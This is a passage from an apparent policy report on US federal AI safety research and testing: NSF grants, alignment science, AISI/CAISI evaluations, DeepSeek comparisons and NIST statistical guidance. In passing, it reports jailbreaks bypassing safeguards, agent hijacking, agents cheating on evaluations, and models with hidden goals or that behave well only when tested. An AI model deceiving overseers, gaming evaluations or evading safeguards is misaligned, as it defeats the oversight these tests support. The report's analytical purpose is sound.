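| Can an enemy defeat it? | Known attacks on the model | Attacks on the whole unit and its network |

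The unit needs both tests. Without the first, it could not tell whether the model or the analysts caused an exercise to go badly, and exercises are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

### Shared methods and the obstacles to them

The Army may use the same commercial model to sort reports that a civilian agency uses to sort benefit claims. If both agencies accepted one well-designed test of the underlying model, DOT&E's remaining staff could concentrate on mission-specific testing. Military and civilian agencies already share some technical vocabulary. DARPA, for example, used NIST's definition of a red team when it announced SABER. Methods for calculating error margins, withholding data and rewording questions don't require a security clearance.

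Measures of success are harder to share. A missed report and a false alarm have different consequences in a benefits office than in a command post, and commanders may weigh the two errors differently in peacetime and in war. The published results of a shared test should therefore give both error rates instead of one combined score, so that each user can weigh them.

Speed is a more serious problem, because a field exercise takes time to plan and the developer may have replaced the model before it ends. Trump wants frontier models in the hands of national security staff "without delay", and NSPM-11 drops the layers of review before deployment that Biden's policy required, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). One clause in the memorandum, which followed a contract dispute with Anthropic, should help by barring companies from materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge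 and approval. Test results should then at least apply to the version that troops have, and automated tests could show which updates are large enough to justify another exercise.

Secrecy makes the exchange between NIST and military testers one-sided. NIST can give its methods to the NSA, which now also tests commercial models, but a military tester who discovers a dangerous failure may be unable to tell NIST what the model was doing when it failed. Civilian agencies could then keep using the model without knowing about the fault. Lipner's advice to publish unclassified evaluations alongside the NSA's classified ones would work here too. Military testers could describe the type of failure without revealing the mission, and NIST could build its own test for it.

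## The NSF safety programme and alignment research without an agency, 2022–2026

Military testers and NIST both measure how well finished models work. Explaining why training made a model behave as it does is basic research, which at American universities often depends on funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 2023 the NSF started a small AI safety programme, funded partly with private money. The programme has since closed, and no other federal agency is responsible for the most basic AI safety research.

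### How the NSF chooses research

The NSF mostly funds investigator-initiated research, which scientists propose and other scientists review. An NSF programme officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, who consider whether the work could advance knowledge and whether it could benefit society. The officer then recommends accepting or rejecting the proposal.

DARPA, by contrast, chooses the problem and sets targets, as it did in GARD. An NSF grant holder reports each year, but nobody compares the report with a numerical target. The NSF's approach suits research where nobody yet knows what success would look like, and it lets the agency fund ideas that no programme manager would have had. But the NSF can only fund what people propose, and researchers tend to propose more of what they already do.

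The NSF can steer them a little by publishing a solicitation, a call for proposals on a particular subject, as it did for its AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

### What the programme asked for

The NSF announced the programme in February 2023 with two private partners, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Michael Littman of the NSF told Federal News Network that the programme aimed for software that stays safe as it adapts to new data.

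NSF's 2023 solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, required applicants to promise end-to-end safety, meaning safety of the whole system and not just the part that learns. For example, a delivery robot's camera software could estimate very accurately how far away people are, and the robot could still hit someone because its planner ignores small errors in distance. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, list their assumptions about the environment, and explain how they would check that the system was safe. NSF accepted that proving safety for every possible input might be impossible, so it allowed experimental evidence as well as proofs.

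One project at the University of Pennsylvania used conformal methods, which turn past errors into a guarantee about the next one. Suppose engineers measure the robot's distance error in 99 tests and rank the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% guarantee they take the error at position

(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

If the 95th error is 20 centimetres, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 20 centimetres, so the robot can keep an extra 20 centimetres away from people. This holds for any camera and software, but only if the next situation comes from the same mix of situations as the tests. It fails if the engineers tested in sunshine and the robot is used in fog. Even in sunshine, one measurement in 20 may be off by more than 20 centimetres, and a robot takes many measurements a minute.

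The NSF offered two sizes of grant:

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Length | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| Most awards per round | 5 | 4 |
| Experiment on a real system | Optional | Compulsory |

The NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two rounds, exactly enough for nine grants at the maximum size. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. The private partners could watch the reviews and read them without the reviewers' names, but the NSF made the decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal. These safeguards were sensible, though the partners had presumably influenced the choice of subject.

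### What the NSF funded

In the first round, with proposals due in May 2023, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or the methods used to control them. Only two were mainly about generative AI: a Harvard project on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on enforcing safety rules in programs that generate sequences, such as text.

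Applications for the second round closed in January 2024. Its awards are harder to total because universities announced them separately. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reported an $800,000 grant to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois. They planned to measure automatically how often a language model makes things up or contradicts itself, which would reduce the need for human graders. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reported that Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 for work on autonomous systems that combines control theory with learning. A list of projects on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, includes a third grant, to George Mason University, for finding and repairing faults in self-driving cars.

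Two papers give some idea of the results. Both acknowledge NSF awards that appear to belong to this programme, along with other funders.

*HaloScope* (2024), from the University of Wisconsin, describes a way to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Training a detector normally requires people to label many answers as true or false. HaloScope instead starts from unlabelled answers and the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each answer. It finds the main directions in which these numbers vary, uses them to guess which answers are false, and trains a detector on the guesses. The detector outperformed earlier methods on several sets of questions and several families of models. The researchers left for later the case where new questions differ from the ones the detector learned from, although the Wisconsin grant was largely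 about that kind of change.

The other paper, *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), proposes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The model first answers the prompt, but the user doesn't see the answer. A second model reads the answer and guesses what plain request would have produced it. If the first model refuses that plain request, the system refuses the original prompt too. The disguise tends to disappear because the attacker doesn't control the wording of the guessed request.

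This defence needs a model that already refuses harmful requests, and it may not work on requests written in cipher. The researchers tested it against one attack aimed at the whole defended system, but not against white-box attacks of that kind, so they avoided only part of the mistake that made GARD-era image defences look too strong. The NSF had ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, so if the award does belong to the programme, the researchers had a lot of freedom to depart from the solicitation.

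Each team also chose its own definition of safety, so nobody can rank the projects as NIST ranked speech recognisers. In February 2025 the grant holders met other AI researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), they could not find one concise definition of safety and wanted shared benchmarks or competitions. Most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical checking of software) or the engineering of computer-controlled machines, which helps explain why so many of the projects were about robots. People in those fields had spent decades proving things about machines and were well placed to write the kind of proposal the NSF wanted.

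### After the second round

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "Archived". The NSF had planned only two rounds, so it let the programme expire rather than cancelling it. Some of the research continues, including work under the Georgia Tech grant, which runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*.

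In the *Artificial Intelligence* chapter of its 2026 budget request, the NSF asked for $655 million for AI, up from $636 million in 2024. The safety programme's $10 million a year was less than 2% of that. But under the request, the computing directorate, which ran the programme, would have lost 17% of its AI funding, while the biology directorate's AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million. The chapter mentions research on robustness and on explaining AI decisions, but no programme devoted to safety.

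The NSF as a whole has been less secure. By May 2025 it had terminated more than 1,700 grants, nearly 200 of them at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). It is unclear whether Harvard's AI safety grant was one of them. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027 the President requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The terminations and proposed cuts may well make the NSF hesitate to start another safety programme on its own.

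### Basic alignment science

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Much of the work is engineering, such as training a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request. Basic alignment science covers three problems that are more fundamental.

*How systems acquire goals.* Suppose a company trains an email assistant by rewarding it whenever users approve of its actions. The assistant might learn to do what users want, or it might learn to get approval. It would behave the same way in either case until it made a mistake it could hide. Nobody can yet predict from the training data which goal a large model will learn.

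Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people would like to monitor this text for signs of trouble. Researchers can test whether the text gives the model's real reasons by slipping a hint into a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the stated reasons are incomplete. A model that passes this test may still omit other reasons.

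*How to oversee a more capable system.* Cryptographers could check the attacks that Claude found, because an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't. A long plan for reorganising a hospital is much harder to check, especially if the model is more capable in that field than the reviewer. One way to study this problem is to give non-experts a question that only experts can answer, let an AI help them, and measure how often they reach the experts' answer, though this works only while some people can still answer the question.

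The NSF's solicitation listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the ways a system can fail silently, and it invited work on methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. The programme would therefore have allowed research on how models acquire goals, but most of its grants went to other topics.

### Which agencies could do this research

The NSF could still fund work on any of the three problems, since it supports basic research in almost every science except medicine. But someone has to write a good proposal, reviewers have to prefer it to proposals from better established fields, and the grant ends after a few years. The largest grant in the safety programme was $1.5 million, which is enough to train small models many times with different data but far too little to do so with a frontier model.

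DARPA has the money and can fund basic research, as it did in GARD. It needs problems that a programme manager can turn into milestones, and the experiment with non-experts would fit that requirement quite well. Research on how models acquire goals is harder to fund this way, because nobody knows what a team should have achieved after 18 months. DARPA and the NSF have since taken up some of these problems in a joint programme, AI Forge. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) describes the programme as covering interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

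IARPA came close to alignment research when TrojAI's testers looked for agents that had learned deception on their own, though only in simple simulated worlds. To go further, IARPA would need a reason related to intelligence work. The NSA may have such a reason because it protects the government's most secret computers, but outside scientists could not count on seeing what it learned.

The Defense Department probably needs the results more than anyone. NSPM-11 requires its AI to be steerable and controllable, and testers cannot establish either without knowing something about the model's goals and whether its explanations can be trusted. But military testers judge products, and it isn't their job to work out how training shapes a model's goals.

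The Energy Department has supercomputers and a broad science budget, so it is the civilian agency best equipped to train large models repeatedly. But its job is physical science, energy and nuclear weapons, and alignment research would have to compete with all of them for computing time.

Testing whether a model's stated reasons are accurate would fit well within the measurement research that NIST can choose to support. But CAISI has little money and a list of models to test, so it is likely to prioritize testing the next one.

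The claim that alignment science has no federal home is therefore false if it means that no agency is allowed to do it. Several are. It is true if it means that some agency has to do it and keep doing it, and three kinds of work suffer most:

- Studying how frontier models acquire goals requires either repeated large training runs or copies of the model saved at many points during training. Agencies usually see only the finished model.
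- Checking whether stated reasons are accurate is cheap for one model, but someone has to repeat it whenever developers change how they train. A three-year grant will not pay for this indefinitely.
- Overseeing systems that know more than any expert leaves evaluators without an answer key, which both DARPA's scoring and NIST's common-task method need.

### The case against a new programme

Perhaps none of this matters, because the companies that build frontier models study alignment themselves. They have the training data, the weights and the computers, and they have a commercial reason to do the work, since customers do not want an assistant that deceives them.

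Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, twice what the NSF had planned for its whole programme. It had already recommended $1 million for basic alignment science at Harvard, where researchers would study whether language models develop internal models of their users and of themselves.

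Existing federal programmes also fund related work. In September 2025 Cornell University began a three-year project on controlling generative models with $594,753 from one of the NSF's standing programmes, according to AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models*. DARPA is paying $1.8 million for research on the robustness of language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The NSF also gave Northeastern University $9 million for a shared platform on which academics can examine the internal computations of large models. The NSF reports spending more than $700 million a year on AI overall. A good researcher can combine funding from several sources. One of the HaloScope researchers, for example, acknowledged money from the Air Force, the Navy, the NSF, a philanthropic fund, Google and Meta.

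This is a strong argument against the idea that alignment researchers cannot find money, but it is weaker on what the money funds. The Cornell project is about steering a model's output, and the Maryland project is about keeping a model's answers accurate under attack. Neither is mainly about why a model has the goals it has. The Northeastern platform is closer to that question, but examining the inside of a finished model does not reveal what happened during its training.

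Participants in the Pennsylvania workshop argued that the government should fund safety research because it is hard to make money from, so companies give it less priority. They stood to benefit from such funding, and the argument seems overstated for alignment, which affects how useful a product is. A better reason for public funding is that a company can choose which results to publish. If its researchers find that a model's stated reasons are often false, the company may fix the problem, keep quiet or publish, and outsiders may never learn which. Philanthropists don't have this conflict of interest, but neither they nor the NSF can make a developer hand over copies of a model from the middle of training.

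Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a more modest proposal when the White House announced its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In comments published by the institute, he welcomed the planned DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and wanted it to include work that industry neglects, such as research on how AI agents interact. This would avoid paying universities to repeat what companies do better, but somebody in government would need to know what companies are doing, including what they haven't published.

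### The British arrangement

The UK's AI Security Institute both tests frontier models, including OpenAI's, and employs alignment researchers and funds others. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research around the world, with contributions from other governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

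The British institute's testers can tell its grantmakers which failures they are seeing, and they can use a grant holder's new method in their next test. In the United States, CAISI would have to persuade the NSF or DARPA to fund the research. But the British institute tests models made by one of its fund's donors, and it relies on developers' cooperation to see models before release. The NSF kept its private partners out of its funding decisions, and those partners did not make the systems its researchers were studying.

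## The AI Safety Institute and its successor, 2023–2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, the counterpart of the British institute of the same name. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. Its first senior staff included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute first had to find developers willing to cooperate.

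### The 2024 agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute in August 2024. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

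The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Even so, the institute had got further than any earlier NIST AI programme, because it could now examine a frontier model before its public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026.

### Two joint tests with the British institute

In a pilot exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. At least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but according to NIST the aim was to practise testing together.

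The American and British institutes also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave each developer their findings before its model came out.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command, the software ran the command on an isolated system, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. On tasks where a user could easily check the answer, the testers counted a success if any one of several attempts worked. This is reasonable for hacking, since a hacker can try again, but it raises the score considerably. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding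 at least once in ten attempts.

The table combines the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The months show when the institutes published the results.

| Test (and who ran it) | New Sonnet, November | Best comparison model, November | o1, December | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
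| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, a negligible difference. The o1 model solved 18, including every challenge that any other model had solved and three cryptography problems that none had. The best single competitor solved 14, so o1 was ahead on four challenges and behind on none. If the two models were equally good, o1 would have about a 1 in 16 chance of being ahead on all four challenges where they differed.

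The December comparison models included the new Sonnet, so the two exercises can be compared, and their results do not agree very well. Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine learning models in the November results, but no comparison model scored above 49% in the December ones. The British hacking and reasoning scores rose instead. The best comparison model scored 46% on the apprentice challenges in December, while none of the same models had scored above 36% in the earlier exercise.

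Some of this may be chance, but the testers had also changed how they ran the models. The version of o1 they received often made mistakes using tools, so they rewrote prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. A score therefore depends on the model, its prompts, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. A ten-point gap between scores from different exercises means little unless the prompts, tools and number of attempts stayed the same.

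For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra software, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

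Both institutes also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and the British testers reported that they could routinely bypass the safeguards. The o1 exercise did not cover safeguards.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The warning was justified because the institutes had only a short time with the model and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so determined users could probably get better performance from it. They had also tuned their agents mainly for Sonnet, which may have put the comparison models at a disadvantage.

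### The TRAINS taskforce

A tester can record a model's advice on altering a virus without knowing whether the advice would work. The people who do know are often in other agencies, and some of what they know is secret. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

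- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and AI Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The subjects they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

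CAISI contributes its access to models and its experience in running tests. The other agencies contribute specialists who can help write the questions and judge the answers, and CAISI passes the findings to the agencies that need them. In the o1 test, an early example, experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the NIH and Homeland Security helped with biology.

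This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it risks relying on an agency's word, as NIST did in 2006 when it approved a suspect random number generator partly because the NSA had vouched for it. CAISI is in a better position than NIST was then, since it can run the model itself and ask more than one agency. But if the evidence for a judgement is classified, CAISI may be unable to publish it, and outsiders will again have to take an agency's word. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, while other agencies handle classified work and the Energy Department runs its own tests of models for nuclear risks.

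### The change to CAISI in June 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The institute survived, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It gave the centre six tasks, some of them new:

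- help write security guidelines and voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- assess American and rival AI systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' systems
- develop and run tests with other agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"

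In 2024 the institute's stated purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only in the institute's old name. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

That wording helps a small office choose its work, but it disadvantages research on dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. Lutnick asked CAISI to look for covert malicious behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems. An American model could also acquire a hidden goal by accident during training, and a buyer would want to know about it.

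Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

MacKenzie was mostly right about the technical work. CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, TRAINS grew, and tests for agent hijacking continued. CAISI also published research on how agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, which most people would call safety research. In 2026 it carried out another joint project with the British institute, according to NIST.

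Carvao was right about the priorities. When CAISI's chief of staff introduced the centre to NIST's advisers in March 2026, he or she listed five focus areas: spreading the use of AI at home, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two are mainly about security, and the science of AI safety is not on the list.

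### Budget and staff

NIST's budget documents give one staff total for all its AI work, so the posts in this table include some outside CAISI. The figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, except the 2026 amount for CAISI, which comes from the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

| Fiscal year | All NIST AI work | Posts in all NIST AI work | CAISI |
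|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51 million | 81 | not listed separately |
| 2026 | $56 million | 93 | up to $10 million |
| 2027 (President's request) | $73 million | 127 | $27 million |

The request would add $16 million to CAISI's existing base, which NIST puts at $11 million. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The request would also cut NIST's total budget by 54%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). AI is the only NIST research subject that would get an increase, so the administration evidently wanted CAISI to grow.

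Congress offered less at first. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, part of which CAISI would have to spend on grants for making AI chips secure and verifying their location.

The 34 new posts would go mostly to scientists and engineers, including two specialists in offensive hacking, at $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Frontier developers can pay much more. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. Five a year would not cover every major release from even the leading American companies.

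### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI has spent some of its limited capacity on Chinese models, as the White House's AI Action Plan required. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and reported these results:

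- *Ability*: the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- *Cost*: one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- *Hijacking*: agents built on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.
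- *Jailbreaks*: with a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- *Political content*: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The jailbreak result is too large to dismiss, and the hijacking result matters to anyone considering giving a DeepSeek agent access to their email. The comparison is weaker evidence about Chinese AI in general, because all three Chinese models came from one company. Testing an open model from a third country would have helped show whether the problem was the models' country of origin or how much effort their developer had put into safeguards. The 2024 Sonnet test points to effort, since public jailbreaks also got past that American model's safeguards in most cases.

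The comparison also depends on how people get the models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so users can run its models without any outside filter. Users reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, which can screen requests and answers. A buyer comparing the models as delivered may want to count that screening, while a researcher who wants to know which model has the better training should try to separate the effect of screening from that of training.

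The hijacking figure is also a ratio, which can mislead without the underlying rates. A model that attackers hijack 48% of the time is 12 times as vulnerable as one they hijack 4% of the time, but so is a model at 1.2% compared with one at 0.1%. Most users would avoid the 48% model but might not care about a rate of 1.2% or 0.1%.

CAISI may also have an interest in how its comparisons turn out. In 2024 the two institutes wrote that their comparisons could not reliably rank models and were not endorsements. A year later the purpose was to rank models, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof of American dominance. In its budget request, CAISI promises to promote that dominance in the marketplace. This does not make the measurements wrong, but it gives foreign governments and companies, which are among those CAISI wants to convince, a reason to discount them.

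CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published its findings in May. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI used nine public benchmarks and its own test, PortBench, in which a model translates command-line programs into another programming language. The public benchmarks covered hacking, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. A chart accompanying that account plots American and Chinese models by Elo score, a scale from chess on which a 200-point lead means odds of about three to one.

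A single score per model makes it easy to see whether China is catching up, but the score depends on which benchmarks are included. A model could improve at mathematics and fall behind at hacking without its score changing. Developers may also have trained their models on the public benchmarks. That is less likely with PortBench because CAISI developed it internally, though this also makes it harder for outsiders to check. In the summer CAISI moved on to GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, so its sample of Chinese developers is growing.

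### Guidance on measurement

CAISI's guidelines for evaluators may stay useful longer than its results on particular models. By March 2026 NIST had published three relevant documents: AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests; AI 800-3, on statistics; and AI 800-4, on monitoring deployed AI systems.

#### AI 800-2 on running a test

The draft of AI 800-2 sets out practices meant to make automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026.

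Suppose a company tests whether its email assistant can be hijacked, using a simulation in which the assistant cannot open attachments. If the real assistant often opens them, a good score isn't a *valid* measure of everyday risk. An agent that finds the answers instead of solving the problems also makes a test less valid, which is why CAISI's work on cheating matters. The test is *transparent* if the company reports the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and *reproducible* if another team can repeat it and get similar results. The two joint tests of 2024 show that reproducing results is hard even when the same testers run both tests.

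Transparency is harder when the model or the test data must stay secret. CAISI's March 2026 collaboration on that problem is with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owner keeps private, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

#### AI 800-3 and the two questions behind a score

In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use, meaning their assumptions about why scores vary. The reason is that one score can answer two different questions:

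1. How well does this AI model do on these particular test questions?
2. How well would it do on the wider class of tasks that the questions represent?

Suppose an AI model answers each of a test's 200 questions four times, and its average score is 64%. The results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder for the model than others, which produces a *between-question* variance of 0.15. The model also sometimes gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next, which produces a *within-question* variance of 0.08.

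For the first question, the difficulty of the test is fixed, because nobody is asking about any other test. Only the variation between runs matters:

standard error = √(0.08 / 800) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

For the second question, the 200 questions are a sample, and a different sample might have been easier or harder. The evaluator has to add that uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.15 / 200 + 0.08 / 800) ≈ 0.029, or about 3 percentage points

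A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from 62% to 66% for this test and from about 58% to 70% for the wider class of tasks. Both intervals are correct, but a company that quotes the first while advertising its model as good at the whole class overstates what it knows.

The calculation also helps an evaluator decide how to spend money. The table shows three ways to collect 800 answers, assuming the variances stay the same.

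| Questions | Runs of each | Error for this test | Error for the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 2 | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |

Adding new questions reduces the error much more than repeating runs. If the evaluator kept the original 200 questions and ran each one 40 times, at ten times the cost, the error for the wider class would fall only from 2.9 points to 2.8. But good questions are expensive to write, and a few repeated runs are still useful to show how erratic a model is.

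If a rival model scores 68% with the same variances, and the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each score. That is 1.4 points on this test, so the four-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. For the wider class it is 4.1 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The evaluator can usually estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the models question by question, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

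In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI based their error bars on how much scores differed from task to task. By their formula, Sonnet's score of 13 out of 40 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The calculation treats the questions as a random sample of the wider class, but no formula can show that they represent it. Test writers tend to choose questions that are easy to write and mark. If real tasks are messier, the true uncertainty is larger than 3 points, and running the test again will not reveal it.

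#### AI 800-4 on systems in use

Monitoring a system after release can catch some problems that testing misses, such as the effects of a new kind of attack or a change of model. For AI 800-4, NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature to find out how organisations monitor deployed systems and what obstacles they face. The report surveys these practices and problems but does not set out a procedure, so a company that wants to monitor its assistant still has to decide which actions to record, who will read the records and when to switch the assistant off.

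## The Energy Department's laboratories as testers of AI, 2024–2026

CAISI can tell developers how to run an evaluation, but it can't grade answers to questions about nuclear weapons design. The people able to grade them mostly work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The department therefore has a share of AI testing that NIST could not easily take over, and some senators want to give it a much larger one.

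### What the laboratories have that NIST lacks

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to a bill from Senator Manchin's office. In 2024 the laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, uses the department's classified computers to check by simulation that the weapons still work.

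The government owns the laboratories, but contractors operate all except one. The contractor, usually a university, company or partnership, hires the scientists and manages the site. Congress gives the department money for particular programmes. The department assigns work to the laboratories, covers the contractors' costs and usually pays them a fee. Other agencies can also buy work from the laboratories. A laboratory physicist working on a fusion project therefore can't spend a month testing a chatbot for CAISI unless somebody pays for that time.

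In 2023 Senator Luján's office argued that the Energy Department was the only federal agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. The argument is more convincing for building than for testing, because putting a few thousand questions to a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. CAISI already does this kind of testing.

The laboratories' computers would help more with secrecy. If a developer installed its model on a classified machine, testers could ask questions that contain nuclear secrets without the developer seeing them, but the developer would have to hand over the model's weights. NIST protected its test data in a similar way in TrojAI, with much smaller models.

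The cleared staff are the hardest part to replace, because a useless answer about weapons design might look plausible to a good physicist without a clearance. The laboratories also have some classified knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, though many experts on those subjects work elsewhere.

### The 2024 agreement with the Commerce Department

NIST's director signed the agreement on 22 August 2024, after two Energy under secretaries, and the departments announced it in October. It divided the testing by subject and by secrecy:

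| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy tests |
| Hacking, autonomy and loss of human control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute, would also negotiate with developers for access on behalf of both departments. Energy would share the results of classified tests with Commerce staff who had clearances and a need to know. It would also share information about its supercomputers and try to give Commerce time on them.

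This was a sensible division, but the terms were weak. The agreement is not legally binding, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. Each department pays its own costs. Energy promised only its "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests for computer time, so a busy laboratory could turn CAISI down without breaking the agreement.

The agreement runs for five years. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI as background, but its legal authority comes from older statutes, so President Trump's revocation of the order did not automatically end it. The department also joined the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024.

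### The nuclear classifier

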